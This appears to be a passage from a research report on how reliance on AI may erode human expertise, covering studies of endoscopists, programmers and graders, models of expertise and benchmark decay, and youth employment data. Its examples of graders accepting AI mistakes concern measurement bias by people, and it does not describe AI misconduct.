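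However, the pathologist sees only what the doctor has removed. Suppose a set of recordings shows 100 adenomas and the doctors found 80 of them. An AI system finds 72 of those 80 and 10 of the 20 that the doctors missed. It has found 82% of all the adenomas, but it scores 90% because the test counts only the 80 that the doctors found, and its 10 extra finds count as false alarms. If weaker doctors had found only the 60 most obvious adenomas, the system would probably score higher, because the test would be easier.

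The Norwegian measure depends more on the doctor, who estimates the size of each polyp by eye against an instrument of known size. It is easy to collect because it needs no microscope, but doctors' size estimates vary considerably.

Doctors also supply the human baseline when a trial compares examinations with and without AI. In the Polish centres, the detection rate over the same three months was 22.4% without AI and 25.3% with it, which made AI seem helpful, but the rate had been 28.4% before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit reported in randomised trials may likewise come from AI having made doctors worse at unaided examinations. This depends on the Polish effect being real, but testers could guard against the problem by recording doctors' performance before they first use AI.

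### Programmers learning with and without AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied how people first acquire a skill. Anthropic, where they did the research, recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers. All had used the programming language Python at least weekly for over a year, but none knew Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several jobs at once. The engineers had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Both groups could search the web and read the instructions.

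People who used the assistant finished the task about two minutes faster, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who had not. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which ask what is wrong with a piece of code and why. People without AI had made more mistakes during the task and had to fix them on their own, which may have taught them to debug.

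The result depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted participants into six groups:

| Use of the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes on task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Left all the coding to it | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
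| Began with questions, then left the coding to it | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the first three groups averaged about 69%, as good as those without AI, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. But the groups were very small, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions may just be better at learning.

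A school experiment gives firmer evidence that the form of help matters, because the researchers controlled which kind of help students received. As Trattner (2026) describes in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, high-school students with unrestricted AI did better in mathematics practice than students who never had it, but worse when they later worked without it. A version designed to guide students largely avoided this harm.

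AI help can even improve learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a supervised trial with 211 people in which those who had used an AI assistant later scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test without it. Most of the gain remained a week later, mainly among people who had asked for explanations. Those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it.

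### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

The Polish doctors already had the skill, so a lower detection rate could mean they had lost some of it. The programmers had never used Trio. Those with AI probably knew more about it after the task than before, but their lower quiz scores mean they learned less than those without AI. They took the quiz minutes after the task, so it doesn't show whether they would have caught up in a month.

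Some evidence points to both effects over longer periods. Scientific American describes a 2018 study of accountants who had relied for more than a decade on an automated system that did not use AI. When they no longer had it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. For learners, Trattner cites a study that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. After they took up AI, their homework marks rose and their scores in closed-book exams fell. The students did not adopt AI at random, so the estimate depends on assumptions about how they would have scored without it.

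AI does not always hold beginners back. In a study of only six doctors, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that those who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. One possible reason the programmers' results differed is that a coding assistant can do the whole task, while the endoscopy AI marks places on the screen for trainees to look at and leaves the rest of the examination to them.

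An expert whose skill has lapsed may need only practice, while someone who never learned it needs training from the start. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying predicted performance on a manual landing approach better than total experience did. Some regulators already require practice. Reactor operators in the United States must work a minimum number of shifts every three months, and those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they return to normal duty.

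Training takes time to help, so an organisation has to start it before it needs the skill. Gan and Gan give an example in which a team loses 10% of its checking ability each period and new training begins to help four periods after a problem starts. The team's existing ability has to last four periods, with a 10% loss after each of the first three, so the team must start with about 1.37 (1/0.9³) times the ability it needs. A team that starts with exactly enough will have 73% of what it needs by the fourth period.

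### Doing the work and judging it

Neither the doctors nor the programmers had to grade AI output. The debugging questions tested a similar skill, because someone who checks AI-written code also has to find errors in it. A colonoscopy also partly depends on noticing what is wrong. But no study appears to have measured whether regular use of AI changes a professional's later ability to grade or audit AI output. Gan and Gan say existing evidence does not isolate the effect of less practice on later unaided checking, and Trattner finds that none of the studies he reviews can substitute for a delayed test of verification.

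Results about doing the work don't automatically apply to checking it, because people can often judge work that they could not have produced. Physicians who write incomplete answers can still grade answers against a rubric. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, argues that this holds only where an easy check exists. Anyone can test a proposed solution to an equation by substituting it back in, but a reader needs nearly the same competence as the author to check a long informal proof. By this argument, deskilling would most harm people's ability to check open-ended work, where errors are also hardest to see.

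The nearest thing to a direct measurement is *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), in which 67 ordinary people spent a month judging whether news items were real or fake and discussing their answers with an AI. Their accuracy rose by 21% on average while they had the AI's help. By the fourth week, their unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower than at the start. Trattner points out that this decline appeared in tests taken right after a session with the AI. Accuracy before each session did not detectably improve, and the study had no comparison group without AI. Tiredness or boredom could explain some of the decline.

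Trattner proposes a better test, in which researchers would randomly assign people to practise checking claims with or without AI, then test everyone on new claims a week or two later without AI. One AI group would see the AI's verdict first, and another would look at the evidence and commit to a judgement before seeing the verdict. Comparing these groups with one that did no extra practice would show whether practising with AI is better than nothing, even if it is worse than practising without AI.

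Gan and Gan suggest how to score such a test for professionals. The reviewer examines a mixture of sound work and work with known errors, and the tester counts both the errors caught and the sound pieces wrongly flagged. Skill is then

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound work flagged),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.645. A reviewer who catches half the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the sound work has a d′ of 1.645. The same reviewer could catch 79% of the errors just by being more suspicious, but would then flag 20% of the sound work, and d′ would stay the same. A tester who counted only the errors caught would mistake this for an improvement in skill.

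With 100 faulty and 100 sound pieces, the standard error of this reviewer's d′ is about 0.25. A true value of 1.6 could easily be measured as 1.2 or 2.0, so the test would miss a modest loss of skill in one person. Detecting it would take more cases, a longer gap between tests, or results pooled from many reviewers.

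## Fewer trainees and the future supply of experts

Even if today's experts keep their skills, someone has to replace them when they retire. In many professions, beginners learn by doing routine work that a senior colleague checks, and AI can now do much of that work. A firm that gives its routine work to AI saves money now, but it also removes the practice that would have produced its future experts. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) calls this problem the "missing junior loop" and expresses it as an equation that can be used to estimate how quickly expertise would decline as practice is lost.

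### A model of how expertise builds up

The equation is

dS/dt = δ · Te^γ · (Tm + σ · Tsim)^(1 − γ) − d · S.

- **S** is the stock of expertise, meaning the experience people need to judge work that no measurement can settle. **dS/dt** is how fast the stock grows or shrinks.
- **Te** is time spent in formal education.
- **Tm** is time spent on measurable work, the kind that AI can most easily take over.
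- **Tsim** is time spent on work done mainly for practice, such as a mock trial or an exercise in a simulator.
- **σ** (between 0 and 1) is how much an hour of simulated practice teaches, compared with an hour of real work.
- **γ** (between 0 and 1) is the weight of education relative to practice.
- **δ** is how efficiently learning time turns into expertise.
- **d** is the share of the stock that disappears each year, for example because people forget, retire or fall behind their field.

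The formula multiplies education by practice, so each makes the other more valuable. Without practice, no new expertise forms, however long people study.

As an example with invented values, suppose γ is 0.5, which gives education and practice equal weight, and d is 0.05, so a profession loses 5% of its expertise each year. At first, new learning replaces what is lost. Trainees do 20 hours of routine work a week until AI takes over 16 of those hours, leaving them a fifth of the practice. New expertise then forms at √0.2, or about 45%, of the old rate. The stock of expertise shrinks until the yearly loss matches this slower inflow, at about 45% of the starting level.

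If trainees spend 12 of the 16 free hours in a simulator and σ is 0.5, that time teaches as much as 6 hours of real work. Together with the 4 hours of real work they still do, trainees have the equivalent of 10 hours, half of what they had before. The long-run stock is then √0.5, or about 71%, of the starting level.

| Years after the change | Practice cut to a fifth | Simulation restores it to half |
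|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 99% |
| 5 | 88% | 94% |
| 10 | 78% | 88% |
| 20 | 65% | 81% |
| 40 | 52% | 75% |
| Long run | 45% | 71% |

When trainees' practice falls by four fifths, most of the loss of expertise comes years later. After one year the profession still has 97% of its expertise, and few tests of skill could detect the loss. After ten years it has 78%. Recovery is just as slow. If trainees got all their practice back in year ten, expertise would recover only to 87% by year twenty.

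The delay could be longer in a real profession. The equation treats expertise as a single pool, so lost practice starts to lower it at once. But the people who lose practice are beginners, who would not have been ready to grade or write tests for years. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that careers last 40 years, people are fit to grade after ten, and the number of beginners falls permanently by a fifth. The number of people fit to grade stays the same for ten years, is down 7% after 20, and doesn't fall by the full fifth until year 40.

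### How far to trust the equation

Catalini and colleagues assume this learning rule rather than estimating it from data on how people become experts, so the direction of the result is more reliable than any of the figures. With the same cut in practice, the long-run stock would be 72% of its starting level if γ were 0.8, but 28% if it were 0.2. Catalini and colleagues suggest that γ is high in theoretical physics and low in entrepreneurship, where people learn mostly by doing. By that reasoning, losing routine work would do less harm to the supply of people who write physics questions than to the supply of biologists who can tell whether a laboratory plan would work.

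The three economists also write that education cannot fully replace practice in many important jobs. In their formula, however, extra study can make up for lost practice as long as trainees still get some. In the example, this would take five times as much study.

The formula also counts every hour of routine work as equally instructive. A junior programmer probably learns more from an hour of debugging than from an hour of renaming files. If AI mainly takes over tasks like renaming files, the profession loses less than the formula predicts. Trainees may also learn while working with AI, as the programmers who asked their assistant for explanations did.

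The model may also be too optimistic in defining the capacity to check AI as expertise multiplied by the hours spent checking. By that definition, a profession with 78% of its former expertise could do as much checking as before by spending 28% more hours on it. That may be true of reading a long contract for missing clauses. But a reviewer who does not know that a step in a protocol would kill the cells will not discover it by reading the protocol longer.

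### The codifier's curse

Experts also help to replace themselves, which Catalini and colleagues call the codifier's curse. When an expert grades an answer, corrects an AI's mistake or publishes a finding, a developer can record the result and train a model on it. In the economists' model, the knowledge that AI can draw on grows partly through research and partly by β · Tnm. Tnm is the time people spend on work that nobody can yet measure, including checking AI, and β is how efficiently digital systems record that work.

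Experts earn high fees because they can handle unusual cases. A tax lawyer, for example, might notice that an AI-written memo has missed an exception for family farms. The correction is valuable the first time, but once it is in the training data, the model may get the next farm right. The firm will then need the lawyer only for exceptions the model has not yet seen, and each correction leaves fewer of those.

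Experts as a group might do better to withhold their corrections, but a single expert has little reason to. Suppose 50 specialists could each supply what a developer needs, and the developer offers $20,000 for it. If the developer succeeds, every specialist will lose $100,000 in future income. All 50 would be better off if everyone refused. But one specialist's refusal prevents that loss only if the other 49 also refuse, so a specialist who expects any colleague to accept is better off taking the $20,000.

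Catalini and colleagues conclude that experts will inevitably keep supplying the data. This is likely in large professions, where developers can easily replace anyone who refuses. It is less certain in the narrowest specialties, where only a few people may be able to judge a question and one refusal could matter. A professional body could also set terms for all its members, though it would have little power over experts abroad.

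The codifier's curse has an upside for AI testing, because the records that reduce demand for experts include answer keys, rubrics and gold labels, which preserve expert input. Physicians' decisions, for example, trained one of the automated graders for ClinConsensus. But if young people see the paid work disappearing and choose other careers, there will be fewer people to replace these records when they go out of date.

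### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

Employment records can help show whether beginners are losing the work they learn from. The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses US payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work language models could do or speed up.

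Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. If each set had started with 100 young workers, the exposed set would now have 89, which is 19% fewer than the 110 it would have if it had kept pace with the others. Nearly half of this gap is growth that the exposed occupations missed, and the rest is a fall in employment.

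The gap has widened from 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of job losses across the economy. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The falls were mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where AI mostly assists the worker.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while it grew faster among experienced workers in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice. This is what the missing junior loop would look like at first, because firms keep experienced workers and hire fewer people who still need to gain experience.

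Catalini and colleagues overstate the case when they cite an earlier version of the study as direct evidence for the missing junior loop. Payroll records don't measure what people learn on the job. A young programmer who leaves all the coding to AI counts as employed but may get little practice. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. The 16% decline that Catalini and colleagues quote was adjusted for changes at each firm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now emphasise the simpler 19% comparison, partly because it needs no modelling choices, and report that the firm-adjusted estimates have become more sensitive to the method.

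### Results from France, Sweden and Canada

Hiring in France shows a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in the occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29.

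But fewer contracts in France are ending too, and total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. When fewer people leave, a firm has fewer vacancies to fill. The number of young people working and learning may therefore have fallen much less than the number of new contracts.

Swedish researchers compared young workers within the same employer, which removes the effect of some firms doing worse than others. AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* reports that employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 6.5% in occupations exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. That is about a third of the US gap, although the Swedish data end in June 2025 and the methods differ. The researchers attribute most of the overall fall in job advertisements to a weak economy.

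In Canada, however, the evidence suggests that AI is not the main cause of the decline in youth hiring. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of exposure to AI. A newer Statistics Canada study, reported in CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026), found that the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI (a relative fall of about 18%) and from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could more easily replace workers (about 6%). If AI were the main cause, hiring should have fallen more in the second group.

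Staff at the Bank of Canada used the same national labour survey and got a less reassuring result. They estimated that in 2015–19, unemployed people whose occupation was fully exposed to AI were on average 2.2 percentage points less likely to find work than those whose occupation was not exposed at all. By 2025 the gap was 13.9 points. These estimates are upper bounds on the gap between real occupations, because none is at either extreme. The rate at which people lost or left jobs hardly differed between fully exposed and unexposed occupations.

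The two Canadian analyses can both be right. The Bank's staff looked at unemployed people of all ages and compared 2025 with the years before the pandemic, so part of the change they found may have happened before ChatGPT existed. Statistics Canada counted hiring and compared 2026 with late 2022. The two also measured exposure to AI differently.

### Causes other than AI

Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed higher interest rates for the US pattern. Firms that borrow to expand tend to hire less when borrowing costs more, and beginners are the easiest to do without. Interest rates cannot easily explain the whole gap, because the gap persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for how strongly rates affect each occupation, and it kept widening long after rates had peaked.

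Remote work is another possible explanation. *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026) describes research which found that working from home weakens the incentive to hire young people, perhaps because they are harder to train at a distance. The effects of remote work and AI are hard to separate. *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (Journal du Net, 2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring for office jobs in France, and notes that the jobs easiest to do from home are also the easiest to automate. In the US data, though, the gap also remains after allowing for remote work.

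Some of the fall in hiring may also be due to the pandemic rather than AI. In Canada, the hiring rate in jobs that involve a lot of coding rose above 5% around 2020 and 2021, then fell from 2.5% in 2022 to 1.9% in 2026. Mehdi told the Canadian Press that firms may have hired too many people during the pandemic, and also mentioned US tariffs and changes in immigration as possible causes. France's DG Trésor, the economic directorate of the finance ministry, adds that some firms blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons.

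The US study has weaknesses that no single alternative cause explains. The employment gap shrinks when the researchers account for education. Something else may be hurting graduates, or AI may be hurting them because models are good at what universities teach. Some of the difference between occupations exposed to AI and other occupations began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the payroll data than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' summary, traces this difference mainly to education, health care and public administration.

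These studies are fairly good evidence that young people are finding it harder to enter exposed occupations in several countries, and weaker evidence that AI is the main reason. They are less informative about the people who test AI, because many exposed jobs have little to do with testing. The occupations that the Bank of Canada classes as most exposed include data entry clerks, receptionists and travel agents, while nurses and dentists are among the least exposed. Programming is the main exposed occupation that AI testing also relies on. If fewer people start out as programmers, testers could eventually have trouble finding engineers to review software benchmarks or to complete tasks while METR times them.

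Poor job prospects could also put young people off studying for these occupations, and many early-career mathematicians already think they are less likely to stay in academia. In the model, fewer students means less education as well as less practice. If study time in the invented profession also fell by a fifth, its long-run expertise would be 40% of the starting level instead of 45%. The extra loss is small because the cut in practice has already caused most of the decline. This extra loss would also take years to show, since students who start a computing degree in 2026 will not become senior engineers until the late 2030s or later.

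### Can AI train experts faster?

Catalini and colleagues think a shortage of experts can be avoided. The AI that removes routine work can also create any number of realistic exercises adapted to each trainee. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) reports Catalini's view that people who practise with AI might gain years' worth of work experience in months.

Recordings and simulators could plausibly speed up training in skills that depend on seeing many cases. A trainee endoscopist finds an adenoma in perhaps one examination in four, and has to wait for the pathologist to confirm it. With recordings, the same trainee could look for dozens of adenomas in an afternoon and learn the answer each time. A simulator can also let a doctor practise every week for an emergency they might otherwise see once in a career.

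The economists' own equation does not allow for such a gain, however, because σ cannot exceed 1, which means an hour of simulation never teaches more than an hour of real work. Compressing two years into six months would require a σ of 4, or a much higher δ. In the invented example, where σ is 0.5, trainees would need 32 hours of simulation a week to replace the 16 hours of real work they had lost. The case for simulation therefore depends on how much an hour of it teaches. The model's value for this is an assumption, and only experiments can measure the real one.

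Experiments on learning with AI have given mixed results. The programmers who had an assistant learned less on average than those without one, while the 211 people in the supervised trial learned more with AI than without it. The form of help seems to matter, since an AI designed to guide school students largely avoided the harm that unrestricted AI caused.

None of these experiments followed people for the years it takes to become an expert. To test the claim about compressing years into months directly, researchers could take trainee lawyers or engineers who have lost part of their routine work, give half of them simulated cases instead, and measure a few years later how well each group judges unfamiliar work without AI. Until someone runs such a trial, the claim is a hypothesis.

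Old benchmarks could supply some of the exercises, because trainees can still learn from a benchmark's problems and corrected answers after it is saturated. A physician could practise on HealthBench conversations and compare their own judgement with the benchmark's criteria. But such exercises leave out problems their authors didn't foresee, which also come up in real work.

Someone would also have to pay for simulated practice, which produces nothing to sell. An apprentice's routine work has traditionally covered part of the cost of training because clients pay for the result. For the invented trainee, 12 hours of practice a week for 48 weeks is 576 hours a year, or about $23,000 in wages at $40 an hour. A firm that pays this may lose the trainee to a competitor that didn't, so each firm has a reason to leave the training to others. Catalini and colleagues want governments to widen access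 to simulated practice, which would spread the cost.

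## What fewer or weaker experts would do to each check

If simulated practice does not make up for the routine work that beginners lose, testers will eventually have fewer experts to choose from, weaker ones, or both. This would weaken some checks far more than others. Lean would still check proofs, but a developer that could not find a virologist would struggle to learn whether a model's laboratory advice was dangerous.

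| Check | Stored expert input | Live expert input | Best substitute | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exams with an answer key | Questions, keys, worked solutions | New questions, searches for wrong keys | Models that flag suspect keys | Strong models bunch together, often well below 100% |
| Grading of open-ended work | Rubrics, gold labels, human work samples | New comparisons, spot checks, updated criteria | Automated grader with an expert's rubric | Scores stay normal or even rise |
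| Human baselines | Task times, recorded attempts | Attempts at longer tasks without AI | Estimated times, comparison with an older model | Wider margins of error, models further ahead of people |
| Domain red-teaming | Prompts, scoring rules, past findings | Probing of each new model | Automated prompts | Fewer dangers found, more false alarms |
| Machine-checked proofs | Formal statements, libraries of definitions | Reading each new statement | Proof assistant | Valid proofs of the wrong statement |

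### Which check would weaken first

Losing experts does the most harm to checks that need new expert work each time, because recorded work remains after the people who did it are gone. Red-teaming is therefore the most exposed. Specialists have to probe each new model, few people have both the knowledge and the developer's trust, and automated prompts cover only the dangers that a specialist has already thought of. A weak panel would also tend to find fewer problems, which makes the model look safer.

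Human baselines would be the next most affected by a shortage of experts, because the times people took on old tasks are little use once models succeed at all of those tasks. Graded work would be less affected, since one rubric can be used for many models and there are far more physicians and lawyers than virologists. Exams need new work from experts mainly when testers replace or repair questions. Machine-checked proofs need the least expert work, because someone only has to read the statement being proved.

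The known errors are only weak evidence against this order. Epoch AI had to correct or remove 42% of the FrontierMath problems, and no comparable figure exists for red-teaming. But the FrontierMath errors arose while mathematicians were plentiful, and they were found because anyone with the problem and the answer can check both again. If a biologist misses a danger in a conversation with a model, nobody will find out unless another biologist reads the transcript, so the lack of known errors in red-teaming is weak evidence that it works well.

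Judging by the employment data, the first check to weaken would instead be testing that relies on programmers. Programming is the main AI-exposed occupation that testers rely on, while SecureBio was able to triple its AI team in 2025. Employment of young people in exposed US occupations began to fall behind after late 2022. Those who missed a first job then will be missing from METR's candidates from about late 2027, because METR's specialists average about five years of relevant experience. The professionals who wrote GDPval's tasks averaged 14 years of experience, so the same gap would not reach people at that level until about 2036.

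On present trends, human baselines for software would probably weaken first, though losing the same number of people would hurt red-teaming more. METR already lacks usable measurements of how long people take to complete 29% of its tasks, mostly long ones. So far this is because long tasks are expensive and difficult, not because there are too few programmers, but a shortage of programmers would make it worse.

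### When experts make more mistakes

A profession can also keep its numbers and get worse at judging. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give a formula for the effect on a score:

r = s·θ + a·(1 − θ)

Here θ is the share of a model's answers that are correct, and r is the share that experts accept as correct. An expert accepts a correct answer with probability s and a wrong one with probability a. Perfect experts would have s = 1 and a = 0, so r would equal θ.

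These invented examples compare three groups of experts. Experts in the last group consult an AI that makes the same mistakes as the model under test, and they accept half of those mistakes.

| Experts | s | a | Model right 60% of the time | Model right 90% | Model right 94% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.95 | 0.05 | 59.0% | 86.0% | 89.6% |
| Weaker | 0.85 | 0.15 | 57.0% | 78.0% | 80.8% |
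| Reliant on AI | 0.95 | 0.50 | 77.0% | 90.5% | 92.3% |

The weaker experts lower the scores of all three models. They also shrink the gap between the two best models from 3.6 points to 2.8 and increase the random variation in each score. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, a tester would need about 3,300 graded answers per model instead of 1,300.

Reliance on AI is harder to notice because it raises the scores. The 90% model scores 90.5%, which happens to be closer to the truth than the good experts' 86%. But the 60% model scores 18 points higher than it does with the good experts, because it makes more mistakes for experts who rely on AI to overlook. The gap between the two best models falls to 1.8 points, and detecting it would take about 3,800 answers per model.

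Inter-rater agreement would fall noticeably if experts became weaker but still erred independently. Two good experts agree on 90.5% of answers, and two weaker ones on 74.5%. But agreement could stay high if two experts relied on the same AI and accepted the same wrong answers. If they always agree on those answers, their overall agreement is about 91%, slightly higher than that of the good experts.

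A tester who knows s and a can work back to the true accuracy:

θ = (r − a) / (s − a)

For the weaker experts, the correction gives (0.78 − 0.15) / (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.90, which is correct. But using old error rates can make the result wrong. If a tester still assumes a = 0.05 when reliant experts accept half the mistakes, the correction turns 90.5% into 95%. To measure the rates again, the tester needs some answers known to be right or wrong, which requires at least a few people who can still judge them reliably.

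*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) bases the same correction for automated graders on human labels, so weaker experts would make it unreliable too. If the experts mislabeled 15% of answers, a perfect automated grader would agree with them on only 85%, and the tester might wrongly blame the grader.

### How often people accept an AI's mistakes

Experienced radiologists have done about as badly as a checker who accepts half of an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

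The experimenters built trust by making the first ten suggestions correct, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The figures may not carry over to ordinary practice, or to testers who have been told to look for errors, but they suggest that replacing senior graders with junior ones is riskier when the graders can see an AI's opinion. If a rose to 0.8, the 90% model would score 93.5%.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, likewise reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. That would make open-ended grading and red-teaming more vulnerable to deference than checking a calculation that the grader can redo.

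In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 online workers assign themes to quotations from community discussions, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. Workers who saw suggestions adopted many of them. When the researchers used those workers' labels to score the model, its measured performance rose significantly.

The usual quality checks would not have exposed this. Workers with suggestions did not rush, and they failed test questions no more often than workers without them. They also felt more confident. The workers were not experts, and several themes could reasonably fit the same quotation, so specialists answering a factual question might be better at resisting wrong suggestions.

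An AI can also make the same errors that people made when they wrote the answer key years earlier. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without a deliberately imperfect AI. The AI had learned from labels in the same public collection as the test images. Scored against that collection's labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the AI's help.

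A radiologist and two trainees then regraded the images and judged 23 of them too uncertain to call. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be chance. The AI's apparent benefit therefore depended on whose labels were treated as correct. The new labels are not clearly better than the old ones, because the three readers often disagreed with each other before they discussed the cases.

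Errors that graders share with a model can also favour that model over another. Suppose two models are both right 90% of the time, and the graders consult the first. They wrongly reject 5% of each model's correct answers. They accept half of the first model's mistakes but only 5% of the second's, which look unfamiliar. The first model scores 90.5% and the second 86%, and the 4.5-point gap comes entirely from which mistakes the graders accept.

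*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows how such a difference can mislead a tester who uses automated graders. On biology questions, one grader's value of s − a was 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for another's, where 1 would be perfect. Corrections that assumed the same error rates for both models could rank the wrong one higher with high confidence. The arithmetic is the same for human graders, so testers need to measure a for each model separately.

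### How fast a benchmark loses value

A shortage of experts would affect benchmarks mainly by slowing their renewal. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe this with an equation:

B(next) = (1 − δ) · B(now) + A

In the model, B is the benchmark's value for measuring AI models. A question is most useful when its difficulty is close to the best models' ability, and it loses value if it leaks. The benchmark loses a share δ of its value each period, while experts add value A by writing new questions or repaired ones. Its value stops changing when the loss equals what experts add, so its long-run value is A/δ.

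In a made-up example, a benchmark worth 100 loses 30% of its value each period, so it needs a top-up of 30 each period to stay at 100. If the top-up falls to 15, the value drops to 85 after one period and 67 after three, and settles at 50. Halving the top-up halves the long-run value, whatever the rate of decay.

This decline is much faster than the loss of expertise in the earlier example, where a profession whose trainees lost most of their practice still had 97% of its expertise after a year. A fall in expert work would affect benchmarks almost at once, so most of the warning time comes before the experts are missing.

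The top-up can shrink even if no expert leaves. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a useful question rises ever more steeply as models improve. If each new question takes twice as many hours as before, the same panel working the same hours adds half as much. Better models also speed up the decay. If the decay rate δ rose to 40% and the top-up fell to 15, the long-run value would be 37.5.

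In the model, expert work is the main source of renewal. People who think few experts are needed dispute this. Automated methods already produce new versions of school-level mathematics problems very cheaply. Esposito and Zhang could reply that their argument concerns the hardest questions, and auditors did reject a third of the olympiad problems that an AI had tried to make harder.

In *No Last Mile*, Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026) apply a similar equation to all the expert work that keeps AI systems reliable, including training and auditing. They conclude that demand for this work will never disappear, and estimate that it could occupy 5% to 7% of all labour in the long run. But their equation assumes that only people do this work. If AI systems could do it too, demand for people could fall to zero even while the work continued. Ansari founded and runs micro1, a company that supplies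 experts for such work, and Esposito is its chief economist, so both have a commercial interest in the conclusion.

### Small panels and high pay

The best reply to these worries is that testers need very few experts and can afford to pay them well. TasteVal used 24 researchers to measure 20 models, and about a dozen specialists probed Mythos Preview. Hiring 24 experts for a 40-hour week at $400 an hour would cost $384,000, a small sum for a large AI company.

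Good sampling lets a small panel estimate a model's accuracy by checking relatively few answers. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 questions by how confident the model was, then sampled from each group in proportion to its size. In simulations, checking just 200 answers typically estimated the model's accuracy to within about 2.5 percentage points. The method works even if the model's confidence is badly judged, because confidence only determines how the answers are grouped. But the simulations assumed that graders made no mistakes. With reliant graders, estimates based on 200 answers would still be fairly consistent from sample to sample, but the graders' errors would bias them.

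Choi and colleagues got less encouraging results when one model judged another without an answer key. They tried 56 pairings of judge and model. Even under ideal conditions, only six would have reduced the number of human labels needed, the best by about 31%. On a second benchmark, with questions that included images, no pairing saved any labels.

Companies already seem to compete for good judges. Esposito and Zhang report figures from micro1 on more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance, who earned on average 15% to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. Those in the top quarter for task difficulty and scarce credentials earned 35% to 50% more, while people doing routine tasks earned almost no premium.

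These figures fit the idea that few people can do the hardest judging, but they come from a company that sells their labour. Some of the premium may also make up for irregular work without paid holidays or a pension. And a premium at one point in time doesn't show whether experts are becoming scarcer.

Other reports also give pay at a single date, so they do not establish that pay has risen. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reports that some professionals were earning hundreds of dollars an hour for training AI in November 2025. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) gives rates of up to $400 an hour for lawyers, $170 for physicists who study solids and liquids, and $120 for software engineers in October 2026.

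Advertised pay also varies widely. *The AI Training Rate Card*, AITraining.jobs' daily summary of job adverts, listed typical rates on December 4, 2026 for law, medicine and finance jobs open to Americans. They ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. Companies seem to be hiring people with very different levels of skill for the same category of work.

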